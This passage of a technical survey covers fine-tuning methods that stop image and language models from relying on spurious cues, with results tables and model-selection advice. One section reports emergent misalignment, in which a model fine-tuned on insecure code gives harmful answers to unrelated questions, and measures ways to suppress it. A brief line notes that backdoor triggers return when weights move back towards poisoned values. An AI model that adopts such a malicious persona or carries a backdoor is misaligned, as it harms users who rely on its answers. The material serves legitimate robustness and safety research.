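L_in is the average of −log Φ_p over patches in the mask, and L_out is the average of −log(1 − Φ_p) over the others. A background patch with relevance Φ_p = 0.9 adds 2.3 to the sum that L_out averages, compared with 0.1 for a patch with relevance 0.1. L_cls is the cross-entropy with the network's own prediction as the target, which keeps the network's predictions close to its earlier ones. After multiplying out the coefficients, the weights are 0.96 on L_out, 0.40 on L_in and 0.20 on L_cls.

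Fine-tuning used only 1,500 ImageNet photographs, three for each of 500 classes, for 50 epochs. The results for ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, differ within the paper. The main comparison and the test of the loss terms give these accuracies, in per cent, with Elisha and colleagues supplying the starting values for the three shifted sets in the main comparison on their project page:

| Test set | Main comparison, before | After | Loss-term test, before | After |
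|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (unshifted) | 80.4 | 81.4 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool older networks) | 13.3 | 27.8 | 16.1 | 24.1 |
| ObjectNet (unusual backgrounds and angles) | 33.3 | 54.3 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other art) | 30.3 | 48.5 | 33.8 | 36.3 |

Unshifted accuracy rose by about a point in both comparisons, so there was no trade-off. The gains on shifted images are much less certain. On ObjectNet, the gain was 21 points in one comparison and 7 in the other. The choice of training classes cannot explain the difference, since accuracy varied by less than a point across five random selections. A separate breakdown by class, averaged over four networks, also shows gains of 6 to 8 points on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, so the smaller figures are safer to rely on. On these two datasets, classes left out of fine-tuning gained about as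 much as those included.

Most of the robustness came from L_out, the term that reduces relevance outside the mask. Removing it lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.1% to 19.1%, but removing L_in left it at 24.1%. Removing L_cls lowered ImageNet-A accuracy to 18.0% and unshifted accuracy to 79.8%, below that of the original network. The detail of the masks also affected accuracy. When Elisha and colleagues used outlines of the whole object instead, unshifted accuracy fell by more than two points, to 80.3%, and ImageNet-A accuracy fell by about two points.

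The method's learning rate had to be tuned for each network. According to the supplement to *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, the best rates ranged from 0.0000005 for ViT-B to 0.000003 for ConvNeXt-V2. The search covered rates from 0.0000005 to 0.000005, so ViT-B's best rate was the lowest tested, and a lower one might have worked better. The supplement doesn't give accuracies at the rejected rates, so readers can't tell how much a poor choice lowers accuracy. It reports that results for GradMask, an older method that also penalises attention to the background, varied substantially with small changes in the rate.

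None of these tests isolates a single cue. ObjectNet changes backgrounds, viewpoints and poses together, so the accuracy gained could come from any of them. The masks can also include a spurious cue, in which case the loss doesn't discourage the model from using it. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow context into the masks, citing water as a feature that can help recognise a duck. On Waterbirds, a classifier needs to ignore that cue. A cue printed on the object would also fall inside the mask.

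### Naming the cue in words

The second method, *StarFT* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), uses text descriptions of possible cues when fine-tuning CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog". Fine-tuning on ImageNet makes CLIP more accurate there but can strengthen its reliance on backgrounds. After fine-tuning with FLYP, which keeps CLIP's original caption-matching loss, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 4.9 points for landbirds on water and 4.4 points for waterbirds on land, but rose slightly for both kinds of bird on matching backgrounds.

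StarFT adds a penalty to the FLYP loss. A language model first lists likely spurious cues, mostly backgrounds, and StarFT appends them to the captions, as in "a photo of a cat in the mountains". For each image, the model being fine-tuned and the original CLIP both compute match probabilities over these captions, excluding those that name the correct class. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero only when they are identical. The penalty's weight λ starts at 0.5 on ImageNet and falls steadily during training.

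The penalty therefore keeps the model's response to backgrounds close to what it was before fine-tuning. It is designed to prevent new reliance on a cue, whereas connectivity-based fine-tuning tries to remove existing reliance.

Kim and colleagues report the following accuracies (%) for a mid-sized CLIP model. The shifted average covers four variants of ImageNet. The models were not trained on Waterbirds.

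| Method | ImageNet | Shifted average | Waterbirds average | Waterbirds worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 68.3 | 59.5 | 87.1 | 25.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 85.6 | 27.1 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 87.2 | 21.5 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.4 | 89.5 | 27.1 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 90.1 | 40.2 |

StarFT beat ordinary fine-tuning and FLYP on every measure. CaRot, which trains the model to agree with a slowly updated copy of itself, was 0.2 points better than StarFT on ImageNet and a point worse on the shifted sets. StarFT greatly improved accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, to 40.2%. This is higher than the original CLIP's accuracy, and a penalty for departing from CLIP does not obviously explain why. It is still below the 50% that guessing between two classes would give.

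Naming the cue seems to matter less than the method's description implies. When Kim and colleagues applied the penalty to plain captions, the shifted average rose from FLYP's 60.6% to 63.2%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6% to 80.4%. Adding random words to the captions raised the shifted average to 63.8% and ImageNet accuracy to 82.3%. Using spurious descriptions instead of random words added only 0.4 points to each, for 64.2% and 82.7%. Most of the robustness gain on these datasets therefore came from staying close to the original CLIP, and most of the recovery in unshifted accuracy came from adding any words at all. Descriptions of backgrounds may matter more on Waterbirds, but this comparison covers only ImageNet and its variants.

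The weight λ controls the remaining trade-off. In the extended version of *StarFT*, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the shifted average from 63.1% to 64.9% and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.0% to 82.4%. The learning rate was 0.00001 on all six fine-tuning datasets, so these results do not show whether a higher rate would change the trade-off.

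## Editing weights and activations to set the balance

The penalty in *StarFT* keeps a model close to its original behaviour while it trains. One can also fine-tune without a penalty and move the weights part of the way back afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this with CLIP. Their method, weight interpolation, mixes the weights before fine-tuning, θ₀, with those after it, θ₁:

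θ(α) = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Setting α = 0 gives the starting model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Trying another α requires another evaluation but no further training.

### Interpolating between two models

The table gives accuracies in per cent for a mid-sized CLIP model that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted average covers five variants of ImageNet, including drawings and photographs with unusual backgrounds.

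| α | ImageNet | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (CLIP without fine-tuning) | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.25 | 77.8 | 63.0 |
| 0.40 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.50 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.65 | 82.6 | 61.4 |
| 1 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 81.3 | 53.8 |

The halfway model beats the two models it comes from on both measures. Only the rows from 0.40 to 0.65 lie on the trade-off curve. A larger CLIP model showed the same pattern. At α = 0.5 it scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, compared with 86.2% and 68.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. On six more shifts, such as satellite images from other regions, the halfway model scored 2 to 23 points higher than the fine-tuned one and lost at most 0.3 points on unshifted data.

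Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift, because its average accuracy on the shifted datasets was within half a point of the best α's. The best value also depends on the amount of training data. When they trained only the last layer on one example per class, a small α worked best, and larger values did better as the data grew.

Ordinary fine-tuning was very sensitive to its settings. After 10 epochs, learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003 differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in shifted accuracy. Increasing the rate from 0.0000001 to 0.00003 raised ImageNet accuracy by 5 points and lowered shifted accuracy by 8. No learning rate, training length or penalty on changing the weights matched the best interpolated models. Only a running average of the weights during training came close.

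*Model soups* (2022) adds that models fine-tuned with different settings but the same form of data augmentation often trace much the same curve when interpolated with the starting model. Choosing α therefore replaces most of the search over settings. Averages of several fine-tuned models did better, lying beyond those curves.

More recent work finds similar effects in other models. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning a large image-and-text model on one set of bird species made it worse at recognising others. Moving the weights halfway back to their values before fine-tuning raised its score on the held-out birds from 71.6 to 82.3, and on the target birds slightly, from 91.1 to 91.5. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied interpolation to language models, but its purpose was to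 recover the variety of answers that long training had reduced, rather than to remove a cue.

### Why the starting model matters

A higher learning rate made CLIP less robust but made the networks in the box experiments more robust, because CLIP starts out fairly robust to changes of image style and loses some of that robustness when fine-tuning moves it far from its original weights. The box networks started out relying on the box, so their weights had to move far to remove that reliance.

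The two-weight model shows both cases. Suppose fine-tuning on a cue-absent set changes the weights on the core feature and the cue from (1, 3) to (4, 3), so a misleading cue no longer changes the prediction. Interpolating between the two models gives weights of (1 + 3α, 3), so the core feature outweighs the cue only if α is above 2/3. The halfway model, with weights of (2.5, 3), follows the cue again, although its unshifted accuracy is still 100%.

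Now suppose the starting model ignores the cue, and fine-tuning on data with the cue changes its weights from (1, 0) to (2, 3). The interpolated weights are (1 + α, 3α), so the core feature has the larger weight for any α below 1/2, and moving back toward the starting model helps.

When Min and colleagues moved defended networks back towards their poisoned weights, the backdoor triggers started working again. This is the closest measurement of the harmful case, and it is also why connectivity-based fine-tuning, which pushes the weights away from the old ones, makes sense.

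A starting model can also be robust to one shift but not another. The *StarFT* results showed that CLIP does badly on the worst Waterbirds group even without fine-tuning, so moving a fine-tuned model back towards CLIP can't be expected to remove its reliance on the image backgrounds.

Mixing in the starting model's weights can help even when that model is inaccurate. On the satellite images, CLIP without fine-tuning scored only 23.8% in its worst region, yet mixing its weights into the fine-tuned model raised the fine-tuned model's worst-region accuracy from 46.0% to 49.5%.

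Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, offer an explanation. They found that interpolated CLIP models correctly classified many images that both of the original models got wrong, which could happen if the two models rely on different spurious cues. In their example, a brown dog stands on grass, and in the training data cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The scores are:

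| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that also uses the background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model that also uses the fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two models gives the right answer even though each is wrong alone, because the dog's shape is the only cue they share. If both used the background, averaging would not weaken its influence.

The example averages outputs, which is the same as averaging weights only when fine-tuning changes just the last layer. It also works only if the two models' scores are similar in size. If the second model's scores were more than twice as large, the average would favour the camel. Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuned CLIP models were overconfident on shifted images. Fine-tuning with methods that limit overconfidence, such as softening the training labels, raised the interpolated models' average accuracy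 on shifted images by about 1.9 points.

When fine-tuning has changed all the layers, interpolation also requires that there be no loss barrier on the straight line between the original and fine-tuned weights. Wortsman and colleagues found no such barrier for CLIP. At every value of the mixing coefficient α, accuracy was at least the weighted average of the two models' accuracies. A learning rate high enough to create a barrier would make the interpolated models useless.

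### Keeping the largest part of the update

Interpolation shrinks the whole update by the same factor, including the useful part. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, tried to remove only the part that carries the spurious cue. Their method, spectral truncation, handles each weight matrix separately:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights to get the update ΔW.
2. Split ΔW into components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ by singular value decomposition. Each component responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, and changes the output along one direction, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ is its strength.
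3. Keep the k strongest components, drop the rest and add the result back to the base weights.

Suppose an update has a component of strength 4 for the task and one of strength 1 for the cue. Interpolating halfway between the weights before and after fine-tuning reduces these to 2 and 0.5. Truncating the update to its strongest component leaves 4 and 0, which is better. But if the cue component is stronger, truncation keeps it and discards the task component.

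Sun and Troitskii fine-tuned three language models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on four datasets. CivilComments and MNLI appeared earlier. FEVER asks whether evidence supports a claim, and QQP whether two questions mean the same. In the last three, the cue is the number of words that the two texts share. The measure is the gap in accuracy between the majority group, where the cue helps, and the minority group, where it misleads. The table shows the largest reduction in this gap at a loss of less than two points of accuracy, with the share of components kept in brackets:

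| Model | CivilComments | MNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 68% (20%) | 41% (5%) | 42% (20%) | 45% (5%) |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 42% (20%) | 23% (10%) | 34% (15%) | 45% (5%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 60% (5%) | 45% (5%) | 44% (10%) | 38% (5%) |

The gap shrank in all twelve cases, by 23% to 68%. A 68% reduction is a factor of 3.1, but the abstract reports a reduction of up to five times on CivilComments within the same accuracy limit, which would require 80%. The table lists the largest reduction within that limit, so a fivefold reduction could only come from a setting that loses more accuracy or from a single favourable run. No number in the paper explains the fivefold claim, so 3.1 is the better-supported figure.

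The accuracy in this table is measured on test data with equally large groups, so it understates the loss in accuracy on the original data. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy on the majority group and 70% on the minority, for a balanced accuracy of 80% and a gap of 20 points. If truncation cuts the gap by 68% and balanced accuracy stays at 80%, the groups end up at 83.2% and 76.8%. The majority group loses almost seven points, so average accuracy would fall on the original data, where that group is larger.

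The method runs without group labels, but measuring the gap requires them. Sun and Troitskii seem to have chosen the share of components using the same balanced data on which they report results. The best share ranged from 5% to 20%, so a user without group labels would have to guess it and could expect somewhat smaller gains.

### Does the cue really sit in the tail?

Several controls suggest that the order of the components matters. On CivilComments, keeping the weakest components instead of the strongest made accuracy collapse faster than the gap shrank. Keeping a random selection gave results between the two.

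Sun and Troitskii also tried low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which restricts the update to a small number of components from the start. At ranks from 16 to 256, no LoRA model matched the accuracy of full fine-tuning while also having a smaller gap. Some LoRA models had smaller gaps, but only because they had learned the task less well. Truncation did better at all three model sizes, although its advantage was smaller for larger models.

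The singular values do not indicate where the cue is. They look nearly the same for every dataset, and it takes about three quarters of the components to account for 90% of an update's squared size. No group of layers consistently held the cue either.

A further experiment shows what happens when fine-tuning teaches a model nothing but the cue. Sun and Troitskii added a marker to the start of every negative film review in the training data and to no positive one. In the test data, half the reviews of each kind had the marker. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had these results:

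| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 88% | about 0 |
| After fine-tuning | about 51% | about 83 points |
| After keeping 5% of the components | about 87% | about 4 points |

Truncation achieved this result only by undoing the fine-tuning. As Sun and Troitskii kept fewer components, accuracy and the gap both moved back towards their values in the base model. On the natural datasets, by contrast, the gap shrank while accuracy stayed near its fine-tuned level. Sun and Troitskii describe the marker as the only thing the model could learn. The text of the reviews also reveals the sentiment, but the base model could already infer it from the text, so fine-tuning had little else to add.

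On the natural datasets, some of the reduction may also come from a partial return to the base model. Sun and Troitskii acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from selective removal of the cue. They did not examine the dropped components directly and tested only classification tasks. Their controls also omit weight interpolation, the simplest way to move partway back to the base model. If interpolation gave the same gap at the same accuracy, the order of the components would matter less than the size of the update.

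Weakening a model's response to a spurious feature too much can reduce worst-group accuracy. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) weakens the response to a chosen feature by an adjustable amount, the neutralisation rate. Worst-group accuracy peaked at a rate of 13 on Waterbirds and 65 on CelebA. It fell at higher rates because a group that still depended on the removed feature became the new worst group.

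### Removing a concept during training

Sometimes every training example carries the unwanted factor, so there are no conflicting examples to give more weight to. This happens in *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code, and it also started giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training examples came from a prompt asking for code with hidden flaws, as if from a malicious programmer. When the prompt presented the same kind of code as teaching material, the harmful answers did not appear. The unwanted factor is therefore a persona that accompanies the task rather than a feature of the input like a coloured box.

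Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks such a factor during training. It starts from a direction in the network's internal activations that represents the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning, it removes the part of each activation vector h that lies along this direction. For a direction v of length 1, that means

h ← h − (v·h)·v

Without this part, training can't lower the loss by making later layers use the concept, so it has to fit the examples in some other way.

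*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compares concept ablation with the paper's own method, GRASP, on a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code. The middle column gives the share of answers to general questions that are misaligned, excluding incoherent answers. The last column gives the share of code completions that contain a vulnerability, the behavior the training was meant to teach.

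| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

One version of concept ablation gets its candidate directions from principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The other gets them from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features. In both, someone has to identify which directions represent the unwanted concept.

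Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of insecure completions by 54 points, from 39.9% to about 94%. The principal-component version of concept ablation kept 83% of that gain and removed most of the misalignment. GRASP kept 97% after three epochs and removed all the misalignment that the test could detect. The test asked eight questions 100 times each, so it cannot rule out a low rate of misalignment or misalignment on other questions. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues probably took the concept-ablation scores from the original paper, since they report none for their second misalignment measure.

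### Finding the unwanted factor in the weights

GRASP needs no labels for the concept. It looks for the unwanted factor in the weights of a first, ordinary fine-tune:

1. Fine-tune the model with LoRA in the usual way.
2. For each weight matrix, find the strongest component of the update, with input direction v and output direction u.
3. Discard the update and fine-tune again from the original weights, removing from each gradient g the part that would change this component: g ← g − (uᵀgv)·uvᵀ.

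This method leaves the concept in the activations, unlike concept ablation. The model can still use what it knew about the concept before fine-tuning, but training cannot increase its reliance on the concept along that component. That limit is guaranteed only under plain gradient descent, and the experiments used the AdamW optimiser, which rescales each gradient. In the one model that Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked, the component's share of the update fell from an average of 0.72 to 0.015.

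Three assumptions justify looking at the strongest component. The unwanted factor must push the weights in the same direction on every example, though the strength of the push can vary. The task must be varied enough to spread its push over many directions. And the factor's push must be much stronger than the task's, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect when the pairing of factor and task is unlikely under the pretrained model.

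Under these assumptions, they prove a bound on how well the strongest component matches the true directions, u_S and v_S:

|u·u_S| · |v·v_S| ≥ 1 − 2m/(a√r) − (sampling error)

Here a is the average strength of the factor's push, m is the overall strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task spreads. A value of 1 means a perfect match. If the task's push is half as strong as the factor's and spreads over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.8, less the sampling error. If it uses only one direction, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The sampling error shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

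Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested two smaller cases with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The strongest component was on average 2.3 times as strong as the next in one case and 2.8 times in the other, which fits the assumptions. But a task that pushes mainly in one direction would produce the same gap in the singular values, so the gap doesn't show that the strongest component is the unwanted one.

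In the first case, the training data consisted of subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP lowered the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, while the model's score for following the style of the medical data stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Removing GRASP's directions from the activations during training instead left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised the style score to 2.85. Removing the directions only when the model answered questions reduced the misaligned share to 0.3%, but the style score fell to 1.18 and the model refused more often.

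The other case used financial advice from Reddit, with 70% of the documents leaning politically to the right:

| Method | Right-leaning answers on other topics | Quality of financial advice (0–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Removal from activations in training | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Removal from activations in use | 0.416 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

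GRASP more than halved the political drift and gave the best advice of the fine-tuned models, but the original model was better on both measures. The experiment shows that GRASP reduces the damage from a poor training set, but by this measure the training set produced no real gain for GRASP to preserve.

### Strongest component or tail?

To target the unwanted factor, the two 2026 papers alter different parts of the update. Sun and Troitskii remove the weak components, while Gilligan-Lee and colleagues block the strongest. Either method could do harm in the other's setting. If GRASP identified the persona correctly, keeping the strongest components of the insecure-code update would preserve it, and removing the strongest components on CivilComments destroyed accuracy.

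In the film reviews, the marker predicted the label perfectly throughout training, yet the model stopped following it when only the strongest 5% of components remained. If the response to the marker had been concentrated in the single strongest component, it would have survived. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that a factor in every training example produces a strong component and an occasional cue produces weak ones.

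The kind of fine-tuning may matter more. Sun and Troitskii updated all the weights, whereas Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which limited each matrix's update to at most 32 components. Sun and Troitskii argue that such a limit forces the task and the cue to share a few components. No one has yet run both methods on the same data, so users have to test which components encode the cue.

### What each method needs

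None of these methods needs a clean set for training, but each needs something else:

| Method | Knowledge of the cue | Starting model | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | None, but shifted test data help to choose α | Must not rely on the same cue | None |
| Spectral truncation | None, but group labels help to choose how much to keep | Must not rely on the cue | None |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Someone must identify the concept's directions | Should not already show the unwanted behaviour | Work to find the directions |
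| GRASP | Someone should check what the strongest component does | Should not already show the unwanted behaviour | A complete second fine-tune |

All four methods suit a model that picks up the cue during fine-tuning. They offer little for the box networks, which learned the cue in their first round of training. Their only earlier weights are random, so there is no robust model to return to, and removing part of the clean fine-tuning update would only bring back some of the old behaviour. Training on data in which the cue misleads remains the most direct remedy for such networks.

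Because GRASP uses no labels, it is also harder to tell which components to remove. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the strongest components and using knowledge of the subject to judge whether to remove them. In their experiments, they already knew to look for misaligned answers or a political slant, and could measure whether it had gone. Someone who does not suspect a particular factor can still compute the component, but cannot use such a measurement to tell whether it is a spurious factor or the task itself.

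## Choosing settings when the validation data are unshifted

Every method described so far has settings, such as a learning rate, a penalty weight or a mixing coefficient. Most people try several values and keep the model with the highest accuracy on a validation set, which is labelled data held back from training. If the validation data are unshifted, the chosen model can still rely on the spurious cue.

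### A selection with published figures

Take two networks that Lubana and colleagues first trained on CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60% of the images. One then went through plain fine-tuning at the small learning rate, the other through connectivity-based fine-tuning. Which one looks better depends on the validation images (accuracy in per cent):

| Validation images | Plain, small rate | Connectivity-based | Difference |
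|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 75.8 | 74.1 | −1.7 |
| Matching boxes on 60%, none on the rest | 89.5 | 72.5 | −17.0 |
| Random boxes | 17.5 | 73.4 | +55.9 |

The middle row is calculated for held-out data that resemble the first round of training. Anyone who selects on images without boxes will choose the plain network, which is 1.7 points more accurate on unshifted data but 55.9 points less robust. The plain network's accuracy lead is larger on data from the original source, because following the box improves accuracy there.

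The plain network's 1.7-point lead on images without boxes is worth having only if misleading boxes are very rare. Suppose a fraction p of the images in use have a randomly placed box and the rest have none. The plain network's accuracy is then 75.8 − 58.3p, and the other network's is 74.1 − 0.7p. These are equal when p is about 0.03, so the plain network is the worse choice if more than about 3% of images have a random box.

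Someone who chose the fine-tuning method with the highest accuracy on unshifted data would not choose connectivity-based fine-tuning in nine of the twelve combinations of dataset and cue frequency.

### Other criteria and what they require

| Criterion | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised-cue accuracy | Labelled images in which one can add or move the cue | Works only for a known, editable cue |
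| Share of predictions that change when the cue changes | The same images, but without labels | Ignores whether the predictions are right |
| Worst-group accuracy | Validation labels for both the class and the cue | Noisy when a group is small |
| Worst-class accuracy | Class labels only | Can miss the cue entirely |
| Worst accuracy over inferred groups | Class labels and a model that already relies on the cue | Inferred groups match the real ones only roughly |

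A model that always answers "cat" never changes its prediction, so the second criterion is useful only alongside unshifted accuracy. Worst-group accuracy is noisy when the smallest group has few examples. With 100 validation examples in that group, a measured accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, and a search over many settings will tend to pick one that scored well by chance.

Worst-class accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any one class. It can be a very poor guide to worst-group accuracy when the cue is equally reliable for every class. With the Waterbirds training proportions, the background-only classifier described earlier has a worst-class accuracy of 95% but a worst-group accuracy of 0%, while the bird-only classifier scores 94% on both.

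The criterion is more likely to work when one class is rare. Only 15% of the people in the CelebA training data are blond, so a network can misclassify many of them and still have a high average accuracy. Selecting for accuracy on the blond class favours networks that recognise more blond people, including some blond men, the smallest group.

### How well selection works without group labels

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured the cost of selecting by average validation accuracy. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on MultiNLI and CivilComments. The table gives test worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets, under two ways of choosing the settings and the stopping epoch:

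| Method | Group labels in training | Selected by worst-group accuracy | Selected by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Class upsampling | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Class subsetting | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Group upsampling | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Group subsetting | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

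Just Train Twice trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats many times the examples the first got wrong. The group methods apply the balancing described earlier to groups instead of classes.

Choosing settings by average accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points. Ordinary training with group labels only in the validation set reached 73.5%, while group DRO with group labels throughout training, but with settings chosen by average accuracy, reached 65.6%. Someone who can label the cue in only a few thousand examples should use those labels for validation.

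Worst-class accuracy recovers much of this loss, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*. Their benchmark covers 20 algorithms and 12 datasets, with over 10,000 trained models. To compare stopping rules, they found the point in each run at which a criterion peaked on the validation data. They then compared test worst-group accuracy there with the best that an oracle could have picked. The losses, in percentage points, were:

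| Stopping criterion | CelebA | MetaShift | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

The average gives limited reassurance about spurious cues, because Yang and colleagues classify only two of the six datasets, CelebA and MetaShift, as having a spurious correlation. The others have rare classes or rare attributes. The criterion hardly mattered on MetaShift, so the evidence on spurious cues comes mainly from CelebA, where the loss of 5.0 points came with a spread of 6.3. These results support using worst-class accuracy over average accuracy, but they do not support using it as a general test for spurious cues.

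Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. On the CelebA training images, a network that finds 80% of blond people and wrongly calls 3% of the others blond has a precision of 82%. A network that finds 90% of blond people and wrongly calls 10% of the others blond has a precision of only 61%, because far more people in the images are not blond. A medical test with the second network's error rates would raise far more false alarms than one with the first's.

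Later studies have tried to infer the groups. One of them, *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024), found that on CelebA, many methods that infer groups for training did worse than ordinary training when they had no group-labelled validation data. The paper's method also infers groups in the validation set and uses them to decide when to stop training.

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) uses a trained model's predictions to split each class of the validation set into two environments, then keeps the setting with the highest accuracy in the worst environment. This method reached near-optimal worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks, even though the minority group's share differed by an average of only 28.7 percentage points between the two environments of a class, where a perfect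 split would give 100.

Inferred groups can have an advantage over labelled ones when there are two spurious cues and only one is known. Ghaznavi and colleagues joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a red or green picture of a digit or a piece of clothing. Both the kind of picture and its colour were spurious cues, but the group labels covered only the kind of picture. Methods that relied less on those labels were more robust to the two cues together. The approach still needs some validation examples on which the cue misleads, because otherwise there are no such examples to separate from the rest.

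### How tuning distorts comparisons

The same choices affect published claims that one method beats another. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues reported worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 60.0% for ordinary training and 84.6% for group DRO with a strong penalty. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% from ordinary training with the same architecture, after searching over learning rate, weight decay, batch size and stopping epoch. Tuning therefore probably explains much of the difference between the two results for ordinary training. A new method that reached 84% would beat the first of these baselines by 24 points but fall slightly short of the second.

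An unequal search budget has a similar effect. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the results of random settings for both are normally distributed with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the best of 5 settings will be about 3.5 points above the mean and the best of 50 about 6.7, so the method with the larger search will appear about 3 points better.

Selecting settings by their accuracy on the test groups also biases the selected setting's accuracy upward. On the smallest Waterbirds test group, where the standard error is about 1.6 points, the best of 50 equally good settings with independent errors would appear 3.6 points better than it is. In practice, the errors are correlated because the models share the test images, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

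Baseline results copied from other papers are harder to judge. Park and colleagues took PDE's strong Waterbirds and CelebA results from its original paper, but got its weak MetaShift result by running it themselves under a common protocol. ElRep, which penalises the size of the network's features, shows the same pattern. The difference may reflect the datasets rather than the tuning, but a reader can't tell. Compared methods also need the same access to group labels, which is why *NeuronTune* (2025) lists methods that use them for validation separately from methods that don't.

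Idrissi and colleagues gave every method the same budget of 50 random combinations of settings per dataset and ran each combination five times. Group subsetting came within 1.7 points of group DRO and took 5 minutes per epoch instead of 39. Group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI, where it beat every other method by more than 8 points. Without that dataset, group subsetting averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for MultiNLI, because only a small share of the sentences contain negation words and removing the correlation means discarding most of the data.

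The methods were most sensitive to the learning rate, but the search included only three values for it. Group upsampling did best at the lowest, 0.00001, on all four datasets, so an even lower rate might have improved it. Some methods depended much more on a thorough search than others. On CivilComments, the five best combinations of settings for class upsampling ranged from 52.6% to 68.3%, compared with 71.4% to 72.0% for group upsampling.

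These results are for ResNet-50 and BERT. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion after tuning ordinary training and about a dozen other methods on seven image datasets under one protocol. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training when judged on overall performance as well as fairness, but a combination of data augmentations improved fairness without lowering accuracy. The optimiser, its learning rate and the choice of pretrained weights mattered most, while depth, batch size and weight decay mattered less.

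Tan and colleagues' measure, however, groups examples only by an attribute such as gender or background, whereas worst-group accuracy groups them by attribute and label together. If two classes are equally common and the background is unrelated to the label, a classifier that uses only the background is 50% accurate on each background, so it appears perfectly fair by this measure. Six of the seven datasets also concern demographic groups rather than planted cues.

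Even the results of a fair comparison may not apply to a new problem. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark often did poorly on another. The paper recommends choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own data.

### Cues that nobody has identified

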